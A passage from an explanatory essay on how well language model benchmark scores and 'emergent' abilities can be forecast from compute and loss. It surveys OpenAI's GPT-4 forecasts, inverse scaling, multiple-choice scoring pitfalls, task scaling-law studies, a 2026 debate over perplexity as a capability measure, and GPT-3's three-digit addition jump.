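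Scores also have a floor and a ceiling. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, where guessing earns 25 percent, GPT-2 scored 32.4 percent, GPT-3 43.9 and GPT-4 86.4. Two later models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, reached 88.7 and 90.2. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent. A forecast that assumed another gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would have predicted a score of 129 percent. A forecaster therefore needs a formula for the whole S-shaped curve from floor to ceiling, and a rough idea of where on it the next model will fall.

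### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

The best-known successful forecast comes from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. A training run of that size is too expensive to repeat with different settings, so the company's engineers developed training methods that behaved consistently from small runs to large ones. To forecast the loss, OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor,

L(C) = a × C^b + c

to smaller models trained in the same way, none of them with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Here b is negative and c is the floor. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the large run began and used no results from it. The test text was the company's own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss fell almost exactly on the curve.

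For tasks, OpenAI chose HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in Python. A program counts as correct if it passes the tests that come with the problem, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that do. The forecast used this formula:

−E[log(pass rate)] = α × C^(−k)

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, averaged over the problems (the E), with the sign reversed. The constants α and k come from fitting smaller models. As an invented example, if the left-hand side is 1.5 for a small model and k is one third, it falls to 0.70 with ten times the compute, 0.32 with a hundred times and 0.15 with a thousand times. These four values correspond to typical pass rates of 22, 50, 72 and 86 percent. The pass rate rises quickly and then levels off, but the quantity in the formula follows a straight line on logarithmic axes, which is easy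 to extend.

The formula closely resembles the loss, but uses the probability that the model writes a working program instead of the probability that it gives to the next token. OpenAI had picked a measure of task performance about as close to loss as possible, and found that it scaled like loss too.

This was a real test, because OpenAI registered its predictions before training ended and the small models had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. But it covered less than the phrase "predictable scaling" suggests. OpenAI had to leave out the 15 hardest of the 164 problems, about 9 percent, because the method uses the logarithm of the pass rate. Zero has no logarithm, and measuring a pass rate of one in a million would take an enormous number of attempts. Every model in the fit therefore has to solve every problem at least once within a large number of attempts. The method can forecast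 how quickly a weak ability will grow, but it can't forecast an ability that the small models don't show at all. OpenAI wrote that it expected the same relation to hold for all the problems, but this is a hypothesis.

OpenAI sorted the remaining problems into six groups by difficulty, based on smaller models' performance. It published the plot for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It reported that the other forecasts were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. This seems odd, since easy problems should be the safest to forecast. The logarithm may have exaggerated the miss. If the formula predicts a pass rate of 99 percent and the model achieves 97, the quantity on the left of the formula is three times its predicted value, although a user would hardly notice the difference. GPT-4 may instead have had a real weakness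 on simple problems that the smaller models gave no reason to expect.

OpenAI forecast a transformed version of GPT-4's score on selected coding problems. It did not publish a forecast of the model's overall HumanEval score or its bar exam result. The overall HumanEval score was 67.0 percent, compared with 48.1 percent for GPT-3.5.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

OpenAI also mentioned that performance on a single HumanEval problem sometimes gets worse as models grow. Other researchers had looked for whole tasks with this pattern. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that offered up to 100,000 dollars for a task that larger models reliably did worse on. Entrants had to supply at least 300 examples and show the trend on GPT-3 models. The organisers then tested the entries on OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind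 models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP, including private models that entrants could not have tuned their examples to.

Of the 99 entries, 11 won third prizes, and none met the standard for a second prize or the grand prize. In most of the winning tasks, the decline in performance appeared in most model series. People found the tasks easy, and hired workers agreed with the official answers on 98 to 100 percent of the examples they checked.

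One winning task asks the model to repeat a sentence with its spelling mistake intact. Small models usually copy the mistake, while larger ones more often correct it, perhaps because they have learned more firmly what good English looks like. Another task asks the model to begin a famous quotation but change the ending. Lower loss could itself help cause such failures, because a model that predicts ordinary text better is also better at predicting the usual ending, and the task asks for an unusual one.

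McKenzie and colleagues suggest three further causes. Models may imitate bad reasoning in their training text. They may do an easier task that resembles the intended one, such as answering the original version of a quiz question after someone has added "not" to it. They may also learn the wrong rule from correct but misleading examples in the input.

The Hindsight Neglect task works in this last way. Each question describes a bet and asks whether the person was right to take it. Suppose the bet has a 90 percent chance of losing 100 dollars and a 10 percent chance of winning 50. It loses 85 dollars on average, so taking it is a mistake even if the player wins. In the solved examples at the top of the input, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. In the final question, a good bet loses or a bad bet wins. A model that has learned from the examples to judge by the outcome therefore answers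 incorrectly. Among the earlier models, larger ones made this error more often.

GPT-4 reversed the trend of larger models scoring worse. Google's PaLM had already done so on several of the prize-winning tasks, where scores fell as models grew and then rose again at the largest sizes. By contrast, on a task in which the input contains an instruction to ignore later instructions, performance first improved with scale and then got worse.

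These curves are hard to extrapolate. A forecaster can predict a steady decline by testing the task directly instead of inferring its score from the loss. But when the trend reverses, a forecaster who has only small models gets the direction wrong. Before GPT-4, an analyst with a good fit to the Hindsight Neglect data would have predicted that a larger model would do even worse. On the instruction task, the analyst would have been wrongly confident that larger models would do well.

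The contest doesn't show how common such tasks are, because entrants searched for them with prize money on offer and most submissions did not qualify. The reversal on Hindsight Neglect doesn't mean that larger models had overcome every such problem, since GPT-4 still corrected the spelling in an example that told it to copy the mistake. McKenzie and colleagues establish that, in models from several laboratories, loss can fall steadily while performance on a clear and simple task gets worse.

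### Wrong options on multiple-choice tests

Performance on most tasks improves with scale, but even this improvement has often been hard to forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the reason in multiple-choice tests, which were the most common kind of benchmark. They ran five families of openly available models on twelve benchmarks, using versions of many models saved at several points during training. For each question, they measured how closely the models' results followed their training compute.

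A typical testing program doesn't wait for the model to write "B". It looks up the probability that the model gives to each option as a continuation of the question, sets aside everything else the model might have written, and counts the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. Suppose the question is which gas plants take from the air to make sugar, and the options are carbon dioxide, oxygen, nitrogen and helium. With invented probabilities, a small and a larger model might look like this:

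| | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide (correct) | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| Oxygen | 0.010 | 0.120 |
| Nitrogen | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Helium | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Penalty on the correct answer | 3.91 | 2.30 |
| Share of the four options that goes to the correct one | 50% | 42% |
| Score | right | wrong |

The larger model has learned that the name of a common gas belongs here, and it gives the correct answer five times the probability that the small model did. Its loss, the measure that scaling laws describe, is therefore much lower. But the probability of oxygen, a wrong answer, rose even more, so the model's answer is now wrong. Forecasting the score would require forecasting the probability of the right answer and of each wrong one, and ordinary scaling laws deal only with the probability of the right answer.

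On ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions. When they compared the correct answer with the other options, this held for only 40 percent. Scoring answers as simply right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The measures ranked in this order, from most to least predictable, in more than 80 percent of the combinations of benchmark, model family and statistic that they checked.

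They also tried the Brier score, which gives partial credit based on how much probability the model puts on each option. It barely restored the link between scores and compute, because the wrong options had already entered the calculation. Smoother scoring, which a related team had proposed in 2023 as the cure for apparently sudden jumps, can therefore still produce unpredictable scores.

All this concerns single questions. A benchmark score averages hundreds or thousands of them, so some of the irregularities cancel out, unless a whole class of wrong answers becomes more likely at the same stage of training, as oxygen did in the example. HumanEval avoids this problem because the model writes a program rather than choosing from a list of answers. Part of OpenAI's success may therefore have come from its choice of test. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested finding scaling laws for the wrong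 answers, because their probabilities tend to move together with that of the right one.

### When equal losses give equal scores

If two models with the same loss always did equally well on a task, forecasters could predict performance from loss alone, without considering model size or compute. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models from 300 million to 32 billion parameters on varying amounts of text and tested them on twelve tasks. All the models used the same text source, tokenizer and type of network, and under those conditions the loss largely determined the score. A small model that had trained for a long time matched a larger one that had reached the same loss sooner. On some tasks, though, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, and the loss predicted the score only below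 that point. A laboratory whose models are all still above the threshold can't tell from its own data where the threshold is.

Loss can be a less reliable guide to task performance when models are trained on different text. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) compares models trained from scratch on different collections of text, and relates their scores to a crude measure of how closely each collection resembles the test, based on how often each word occurs, regardless of order. Models did better on a benchmark when its words were common in their training text, and choosing documents to increase the overlap raised the score. A change in training text can therefore improve a model's score on a particular benchmark with little change in its general ability to predict text. Ranking models from different laboratories by their loss on one body of text may give the wrong order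 for a task whose vocabulary is common in only one model's training text.

### Forecasting averages and forecasting single tasks

Researchers measuring forecasting errors have repeatedly found the same gap that GPT-3 showed between its smooth average and its scattered results on single tasks. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, David Owen (2024) used eleven types of model spanning five orders of magnitude in compute, and repeatedly forecast the scores of larger models from those of smaller ones. When the larger models used ten times the compute, a much smaller increase than the thousandfold one in OpenAI's forecast, his predictions for the average of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult tasks, missed by 6 percentage points on average. For single tasks in the larger BIG-Bench collection, they missed by 18. With errors of that size, a forecast of 50 percent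 on a task could often mean a score anywhere from 32 to 68, which is better than guessing but not much help to someone deciding whether a model can do a job.

For *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (2024), Samir Yitzhak Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They could forecast a model's loss from runs that used 1/300 of its training compute, but forecasting its average error on 17 tasks required runs that used 1/20. They had chosen these tasks from 46 because a small model already did clearly better than chance on them. As with OpenAI's choice of programming problems, the forecasts covered only abilities that had already begun to appear.

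Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho (2025) went back to the full list of tasks in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, plotting the score on each task against the loss to look for a simple, regular relation. They found one in 39 percent of the 46 tasks. In the rest, scores got worse as loss fell, jumped, fluctuated or showed no trend. Seemingly harmless changes in the set-up, such as measuring the loss on a different text, could alter the pattern for the same task. The 39 percent figure depends on the tasks in that list and on fairly small models, some of which may have been too weak for the harder tests. It is still a useful warning about the published laws, because researchers are more likely to publish a law for a task that has one.

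Several teams have since reported better results. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Akshita Bhagia and colleagues (2024) forecast accuracy in two steps. They first predicted a model's loss on a task's correct answers from the model's size and the amount of training text, then converted that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. The small models used to make the forecasts took 1 percent of the compute of the two target models, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters. On four multiple-choice tasks, the forecasts came within 2 percentage points of the actual accuracy for both target models. On four others, the average error was 6.9 points, often because scores fluctuated more from one stage of training to the next.

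Chengyin Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, grouped questions by how their difficulty changed with scale, much as OpenAI had done with HumanEval. They extrapolated only the groups that behaved regularly, and used these to estimate the score on the whole test. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the average error over eight benchmarks was under 2 percentage points. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted accuracy directly from compute. They argued that when loss is predicted first, errors in that prediction carry over into the estimate of accuracy. With a fixed ratio of training text to model size, the negative logarithm of accuracy followed a power law in compute on several popular benchmarks, for models of up to 17 billion parameters.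 OpenAI had used nearly the same formula in 2023.

Given these results, the pessimism of 2024 looks somewhat excessive. A team that controls its own training and works carefully on each benchmark can often forecast a model's score to within a few points, even when the model uses a hundred times as much compute as the test runs. But most of these benchmarks were already several years old, and researchers had chosen them knowing that models improve on them. The forecasts were also for models that had only been pre-trained.

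Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of about a hundred public models instead of training their own for *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They found that a few underlying numbers for each model accounted for nearly all the differences between the models' scores. Within a family of models that share a recipe, these numbers rise with the logarithm of compute, though families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. The score on a new task follows an S-shaped curve in these numbers. Using only weaker models, the researchers could predict how several abilities that others had called sudden would develop in stronger ones. They also predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent on multi-step tasks from its scores on simpler tests.

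That last result shows that one score of a finished model can be inferred from its other scores. Before a training run, however, an engineer has to forecast a model that doesn't exist yet. That requires knowing how efficient its recipe will be, which nobody knows for a new recipe. The result does suggest why average scores are so predictable. If scores on most tests depend largely on the same few numbers, a model that improves at all tends to improve on many tests at once.

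### Perplexity as a yardstick

By late 2026 the question had become practical, because the largest laboratories were discussing limits on how capable their models should be allowed to get, and setting a limit requires a way to measure capability. On November 22, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) proposed using perplexity, which ranks models in the same order as the loss. In his view, most of the techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data, so progress should be tracked in that predictor.

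OpenAI had privately tracked its models' loss since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki, the chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models from GPT-3.5 onwards, measured on internal code that OpenAI kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. He expected the next important abilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, possibly as soon as 2027.

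The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the curve's vertical axis. OpenAI attached the open mathematical problems to 0.76 after the fact, so the curve is weaker evidence that lower loss brings new abilities than it looks by itself. Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 is unusual because it names a value of the loss in advance, and the coming models will test that forecast.

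Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss "an excellent research tool" and agreed that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But he objected to basing a limit on it, because loss doesn't measure what a model later learns from reinforcement learning. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), he added that a laboratory can change its loss by choosing a different training set-up or test format, and that a cap on loss would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

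Kaplan supported the objection with figures for finished models, in which the capability score comes from an index that Anthropic maintains:

| Model | Loss after pre-training | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but different scores, of 130, 133 and 140.

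In the same table, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both lack the long reasoning training that OpenAI gave o1 and o3, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. Loss may therefore rank models well only when they have had similar post-training. But this comparison covers only two models, and Anthropic compiled the index itself. Anthropic's models also can't be placed on OpenAI's curve, because each company measures loss on its own code and only the slopes are comparable.

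Vladimir Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested the idea on 19 openly available reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured the loss of the pre-trained model behind each one on text newer than its training data. He measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. A formula using only the loss and the release date accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the index. But among models with the same loss, the index still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models were improving. The margin of error on that share runs from 35 to 75 percent.

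Half is a large share for something that the loss curve leaves out. But the other half did go along with lower loss, so Ivanov's result supports Pachocki's choice of measure almost as much as it supports Kaplan's criticism. The formula describes models that already existed, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading closed models. Ivanov got much the same result with ordinary web text, which weakens the technical objection that OpenAI's use of code makes recent models look better than they are because laboratories now train more heavily on code.

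The timing of progress suggests that loss is an incomplete measure of capability. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's 13 published loss values for the evaluation organisation METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration in its own index to April 2024, when the best scores began to rise almost twice as fast. Reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived at about that time, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on the published curve, though most users could easily tell them apart.

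When the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, the capability indices showed no matching break. METR researchers have proposed a hypothesis to explain this, which the Swedish site Techkoll describes in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They suggest that models differ in how well they use a longer answer, which a measure of loss on single tokens doesn't reflect. The mismatch may also have simpler causes. Epoch's index covers the best models from all laboratories, while the loss curve covers only OpenAI's. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens along the way, and it admits that its test text is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the loss curve could be an artifact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

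Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than their headlines suggest. Neither doubts that loss tracks the quality of pre-training. In 2020, pre-training was nearly all of the work of making a language model, so a forecast of its result was also a forecast of the finished model. Now much of what a model can do comes from a different stage, and the loss curve gives no information about that stage.

The second proposition, that one can predict how well the next model will do a given task from its scale or loss, is therefore true only in a restricted form. Before post-training, a laboratory that keeps its methods and data the same can forecast averages over many tasks, and single tasks on which its small models already succeed now and then. The best of these forecasts have extended to models trained with a hundred or a thousand times the compute of the runs they were based on. Loss has been a poor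 guide to performance on tasks that the small models fail completely or where the trend is about to turn, and no one has shown a general way to identify such tasks in advance. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 were a real achievement within these limits, but Altman's claim of "continuous and predictable gains" goes well beyond them.

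## The abilities reported to appear suddenly

Forecasts are weakest for tasks that small models fail completely. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers collected dozens of such tasks on which a larger model did well, often with little sign of improvement in smaller models. The best-known example is three-digit addition in GPT-3.

Brown and colleagues wrote ten arithmetic tests of 2,000 random problems each. For three-digit addition, they drew two whole numbers between 0 and 999 and asked for the sum, as in "What is 556 plus 497?" Each model first saw fifty solved sums, and an answer counted only if it was exactly right. The two-digit addition test used numbers below 100.

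| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Three-digit sums right, of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.15% | 3 |
| 350 million | 4.1% | 0.45% | 9 |
| 760 million | 3.5% | 0.30% | 6 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.55% | 11 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% | 15 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.90% | 18 |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.40% | 168 |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% | 1,608 |

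Over the first six rows, model size increases more than fiftyfold, but the three-digit score rises by less than one percentage point. The next model, about twice as large, got nine times as many sums right, and the largest got four in five right. Solved examples in the input helped, but they don't explain the difference. With no examples, the largest model still scored 34 percent, four times the score of the 13-billion-parameter model with fifty examples.

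### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) presents this result alongside two others. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent on MMLU, where random guessing would score about 25 percent, while the version with 280 billion scored 60 percent. In a series of Google models that write computer programs, the model with 68 billion parameters solved 6 percent of the programming problems and the one with 138 billion solved 13 percent. The previous hundredfold increase in size had brought only very small gains. The programming result is the least sudden of the three, since a model twice as large solved about twice as many problems.

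Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic argued that such jumps are compatible with smooth scaling laws, because any one task makes up a tiny part of the average loss. They compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than single days.

The comparison with weather explains how a smooth average can hide irregular parts, but it doesn't explain the jumps. Temperatures go up and down from day to day, whereas once GPT-3 models were large enough to do arithmetic, larger ones could do it too. Forecasters also know what kinds of weather are possible, but nobody had a list of the abilities a larger model might acquire. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that it was not clear when or why the jumps happen.

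The main concern in "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" (2022) was that predictable loss would encourage companies to build and release large models whose abilities nobody could foresee. Some abilities stay unknown even after training because nobody has yet tried an input that would reveal them. For example, the makers of the game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic.

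### BIG-bench and PaLM

Three examples are too few to show how common jumps are. BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark) offered a broader sample. According to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), whose author contributed to the benchmark, 450 people from 132 institutions supplied 204 tasks in linguistics, mathematics, common sense, science and other fields. They aimed for problems they believed models of the time could not solve. They tested models ranging from millions to hundreds of billions of parameters and had human experts attempt the tasks too. The models' scores rose with scale but remained poor compared with people's.

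The BIG-bench team introduced two measures for the shape of a task's curve, which *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) restates. Both start from the steps, meaning the differences in score between each model and the next larger one:

linearity = range / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = range / √(median of the squared steps)

The range is the best score minus the worst, made negative if the model with the best score is smaller than the model with the worst. If eight models improve in equal steps, both measures equal 7. One huge step among many tiny ones raises the mean a lot but barely changes the median, so linearity falls and breakthroughness rises sharply. For the GPT-3 scores above, three-digit addition has a linearity of 2.9 and a breakthroughness of 321. Two-digit addition, where the smaller models had already made some progress, has a linearity of 4.1 and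 a breakthroughness of 33.

These figures are less reliable than they look. The 321 depends on a median step of a quarter of a percentage point, or five sums out of 2,000. If the median step had been ten sums, breakthroughness would have halved. The formulas also use only the order of the models, not how much they differ in size. GPT-3's last step covers a thirteenfold increase in size and the others about a twofold one, but all count equally.

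*Artificial Scientific Discovery* reports that performance tended to improve gradually on tasks that rely on knowledge or memory. Breakthroughs, or sudden improvements, were more common on tasks with several steps or components, and on tasks with brittle scoring rules, which mark an answer wrong for a small slip. DeepMind's results for Gopher on BIG-bench, in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), fit part of this pattern. Scale brought large gains on memorisation but made little difference to mathematics or to tasks with several steps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), names three of the tasks that scored high for breakthroughs: recognising figures of speech, identifying chemical elements, and a modified form of arithmetic.

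A jump can also occur while a single model is training. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) compares 12 linear BIG-bench tasks with 6 breakthrough tasks. Scores on the linear tasks rose gradually, while scores on the breakthrough tasks climbed steeply once the models' perplexity on ordinary text fell below 8 (a loss of about 2.1). At that point the 30- and 175-billion-parameter models also began to separate right answers from wrong ones more clearly.

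PaLM, which Google announced in April 2022, showed the most jumps. In the announcement, *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, Narang and Chowdhery (2022) wrote of "breakthrough capabilities" and singled out telling cause from effect, understanding combinations of concepts, and guessing a film from a row of emoji. PaLM also solved 58 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, after seeing eight examples with the reasoning written out. The previous best, 55 percent, came from a version of GPT-3 that was trained on 7,500 such problems and used a calculator, with a separate program to check its answers. Yet PaLM's average score over 58 BIG-bench tasks rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of its size, as the averages of earlier models had.

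### The list of emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues brought these results together later in 2022. They plotted scores against training compute on a logarithmic axis, with one point per model, for five families of models. They noted the point at which each score left chance, and they called a technique emergent too if it was useless or harmful in small models and helpful in large ones. These are some of the thresholds they listed:

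| What appears | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit from writing out the steps in eight-digit addition, after fine-tuning | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Benefit from writing out the reasoning in mathematical word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Above-chance average on MMLU | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
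| Truthful answers on TruthfulQA | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

TruthfulQA is a set of questions selected to make GPT-3 give wrong answers, and no GPT-3 model scored above chance on it. The largest Gopher model scored more than 20 percentage points above chance.

The compute thresholds in the table differ by a factor of about 28,000. Wei and colleagues offered only intuitions about what determines them. A problem that takes many steps, each depending on the last, may need a network with at least that many layers, because each layer can do only a limited part of the work. Letting the model write down intermediate results eases that limit, which may be why addition with written steps appears so early in the table. Answering factual questions may require enough parameters to store the facts.

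For BIG-bench, two members of the team sorted 210 tasks by hand. They judged 58 to improve smoothly and 67 to be emergent, 25 of them with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 only with PaLM. No model beat chance on another 45, and the remaining 40 fitted none of these groups. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports that most BIG-bench tasks improved smoothly, but this count has more emergent tasks than smooth ones. The classification depends heavily on who sorts the tasks and which models they include, since the 42 would have looked flat before PaLM. Identifying chemical elements is on the smooth list, although Wei and colleagues use it elsewhere in the same paper as an example of a jump. Of the three abilities in Google's announcement, they classed two as emergent and the third, telling cause from effect, as smooth.

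Wei and colleagues also did not find the pattern that the BIG-bench team had reported, and they concluded that there were no clear trends. Emergent tasks were most common in categories such as analogies, truthfulness and social reasoning, and surprisingly rare in arithmetic. Performance on tasks with several steps often still did not improve with scale.

Wei later extended the list to 137 entries in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. Sixty-seven of these are BIG-bench tasks, and 51 are subjects within MMLU. The scores on MMLU subjects, such as history and law, come from the same models answering the same kind of four-option question. A model that learns to handle such questions can improve on dozens of subjects at once, so the 137 entries are far from independent discoveries.

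### Word in Context

The Word in Context test best supported the scaling view. GPT-3 scored 49.4 percent on it, and Brown and colleagues could not raise the score by rephrasing the question. They noticed that GPT-3 was weak at several tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text. GPT-3 reads from left to right, so it processes the first sentence without any information from the second. They suggested building a model of the same size that reads in both directions.

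Google did not make that change in PaLM. The 62-billion-parameter version stayed near chance, but the 540-billion-parameter version rose clearly above it, so GPT-3's failure was not a permanent limit of left-to-right models. All the PaLM models came from the same project and were trained on the same amount of text, which makes this a fairly clean comparison of sizes.

The suggested change might still have worked. In Brown and colleagues' table of results, the larger BERT, which reads in both directions and has about 1/500 of GPT-3's parameters, scored 69.6 percent on the same test. BERT had trained on labelled examples of the task and GPT-3 had not, so the gap between their scores doesn't measure the effect of reading direction. But BERT's score does show that a model could pass the test at a far smaller scale than PaLM's.

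### How firm the thresholds are

Wei and colleagues were more careful about this than many people who cited them. They wrote that the scale at which an ability appears is "not an immutable property of the ability" and said they did not claim that any particular scale was necessary. In their own data, the threshold varied between models. On the modified arithmetic task, GPT-3 improved sharply at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA at 68 billion. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion had not, despite using less training compute than either. Better training text, with more code and more languages, may be the reason. Wei and colleagues expected thresholds to fall further as methods improved, and they did fall in later small models.

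The curves also rest on very few models. Wei and colleagues had 13 sizes of LaMDA and 8 of GPT-3, but only 4 each of Gopher and Chinchilla and 3 of PaLM. Gopher has no version between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters. Its MMLU score could have jumped within that gap or risen steadily, by about 6 percentage points with every doubling. PaLM's success on Word in Context is a difference between two models, one almost nine times the size of the other. LaMDA gives better evidence for abruptness because its sizes are closer together. Its arithmetic score stayed near zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose between models about five times apart.

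### Three meanings of "emergent"

Taken literally, the definition that Wei and colleagues gave would cover even a score that crept up from chance over a dozen sizes. Their description of the graphs adds that the rise must be sudden, and they infer that nobody could have predicted it from the smaller models. Wei and Tay (2022), in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, add that these abilities are "not explicitly encoded in pre-training". Berti and colleagues note that many people use the word for that last feature alone, whatever the shape of the curve. (Physicists have a stricter meaning, which concerns how a system is organised inside.)

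"Emergent" can mean sudden, unforeseen or not explicitly trained for, and an ability can be one of these without the others. Google's engineers trained LaMDA models to write out the steps of eight-digit addition, but doing so helped only above a certain size. Nobody trained GPT-3 to restore a word whose letters had been rotated, such as "lyinevitab" for "inevitably", yet its score on that task rose gradually across all eight model sizes, from 5 percent to 38. What players typed into AI Dungeon revealed wider abilities that people had not expected, though the model's size had not changed.

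Three-digit addition counts as an ability that was not explicitly trained for, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict text, although web pages do contain sums. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 addition problems, written with a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17 of them. A model that could only recall those 17 answers would have scored 0.85 percent. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as forgetting to carry a 1, which suggests calculation rather than recall. But the search would have missed sums in tables or in other wordings, and according to *Language Model Behavior* (2023), models do arithmetic much better with numbers that are common in text.

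GPT-3 had not fully learned the school method either. It got 80 percent of three-digit sums right, so if its errors were independent slips on single digits, it should have got around 70 percent of five-digit sums right. It got fewer than 10 percent. One reason may be that its tokenizer cuts long numbers into pieces of irregular length. Google gave every digit its own token in PaLM, and Narang and Chowdhery suspected that this helped with mathematics.

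The rise was also sudden, at least in the score that Brown and colleagues used. They tested no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the shape of the rise in that range is unknown. Even if the score rose evenly across that gap, it gained about 19 percentage points with each doubling of size, compared with less than one point in total from 125 million to 6.7 billion. Critics have argued that such a curve gets its shape from a scoring rule that gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit.

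Whether the jump could have been foreseen depends on which scores a forecaster used. Using only the three-digit scores of models up to 6.7 billion parameters, a forecaster would have predicted about 1.5 percent for the largest model with a straight line on a logarithmic size axis, or about 4 percent with a power law, both far below the actual 80 percent. The two-digit scores gave more warning, since they had reached 12 percent at 6.7 billion parameters and 55 percent at 13 billion, while three-digit addition was still below 10 percent.

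*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), published by OpenAI a few months after GPT-3, reports that the loss on the right answers to arithmetic questions fell smoothly as models grew, though with visible "phases of learning". A lower loss means that the model gave the right answer a higher probability. A simpler test in the same paper illustrates the phases by asking models for the first and second presidents of the United States. Tiny models gave neither name much probability. Larger ones put most of the probability on George Washington both times, so they favored a president's name but didn't distinguish the first president from the second. Only still larger models got both right.

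Anyone tracking these probabilities would have had reason to expect larger models to learn to add eventually. But OpenAI's team drew the curves after GPT-3 existed, and the curves alone did not show whether models would need 20 billion parameters or 2 trillion to add three-digit numbers reliably.

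## Whether the sudden jumps were real or produced by the measurement

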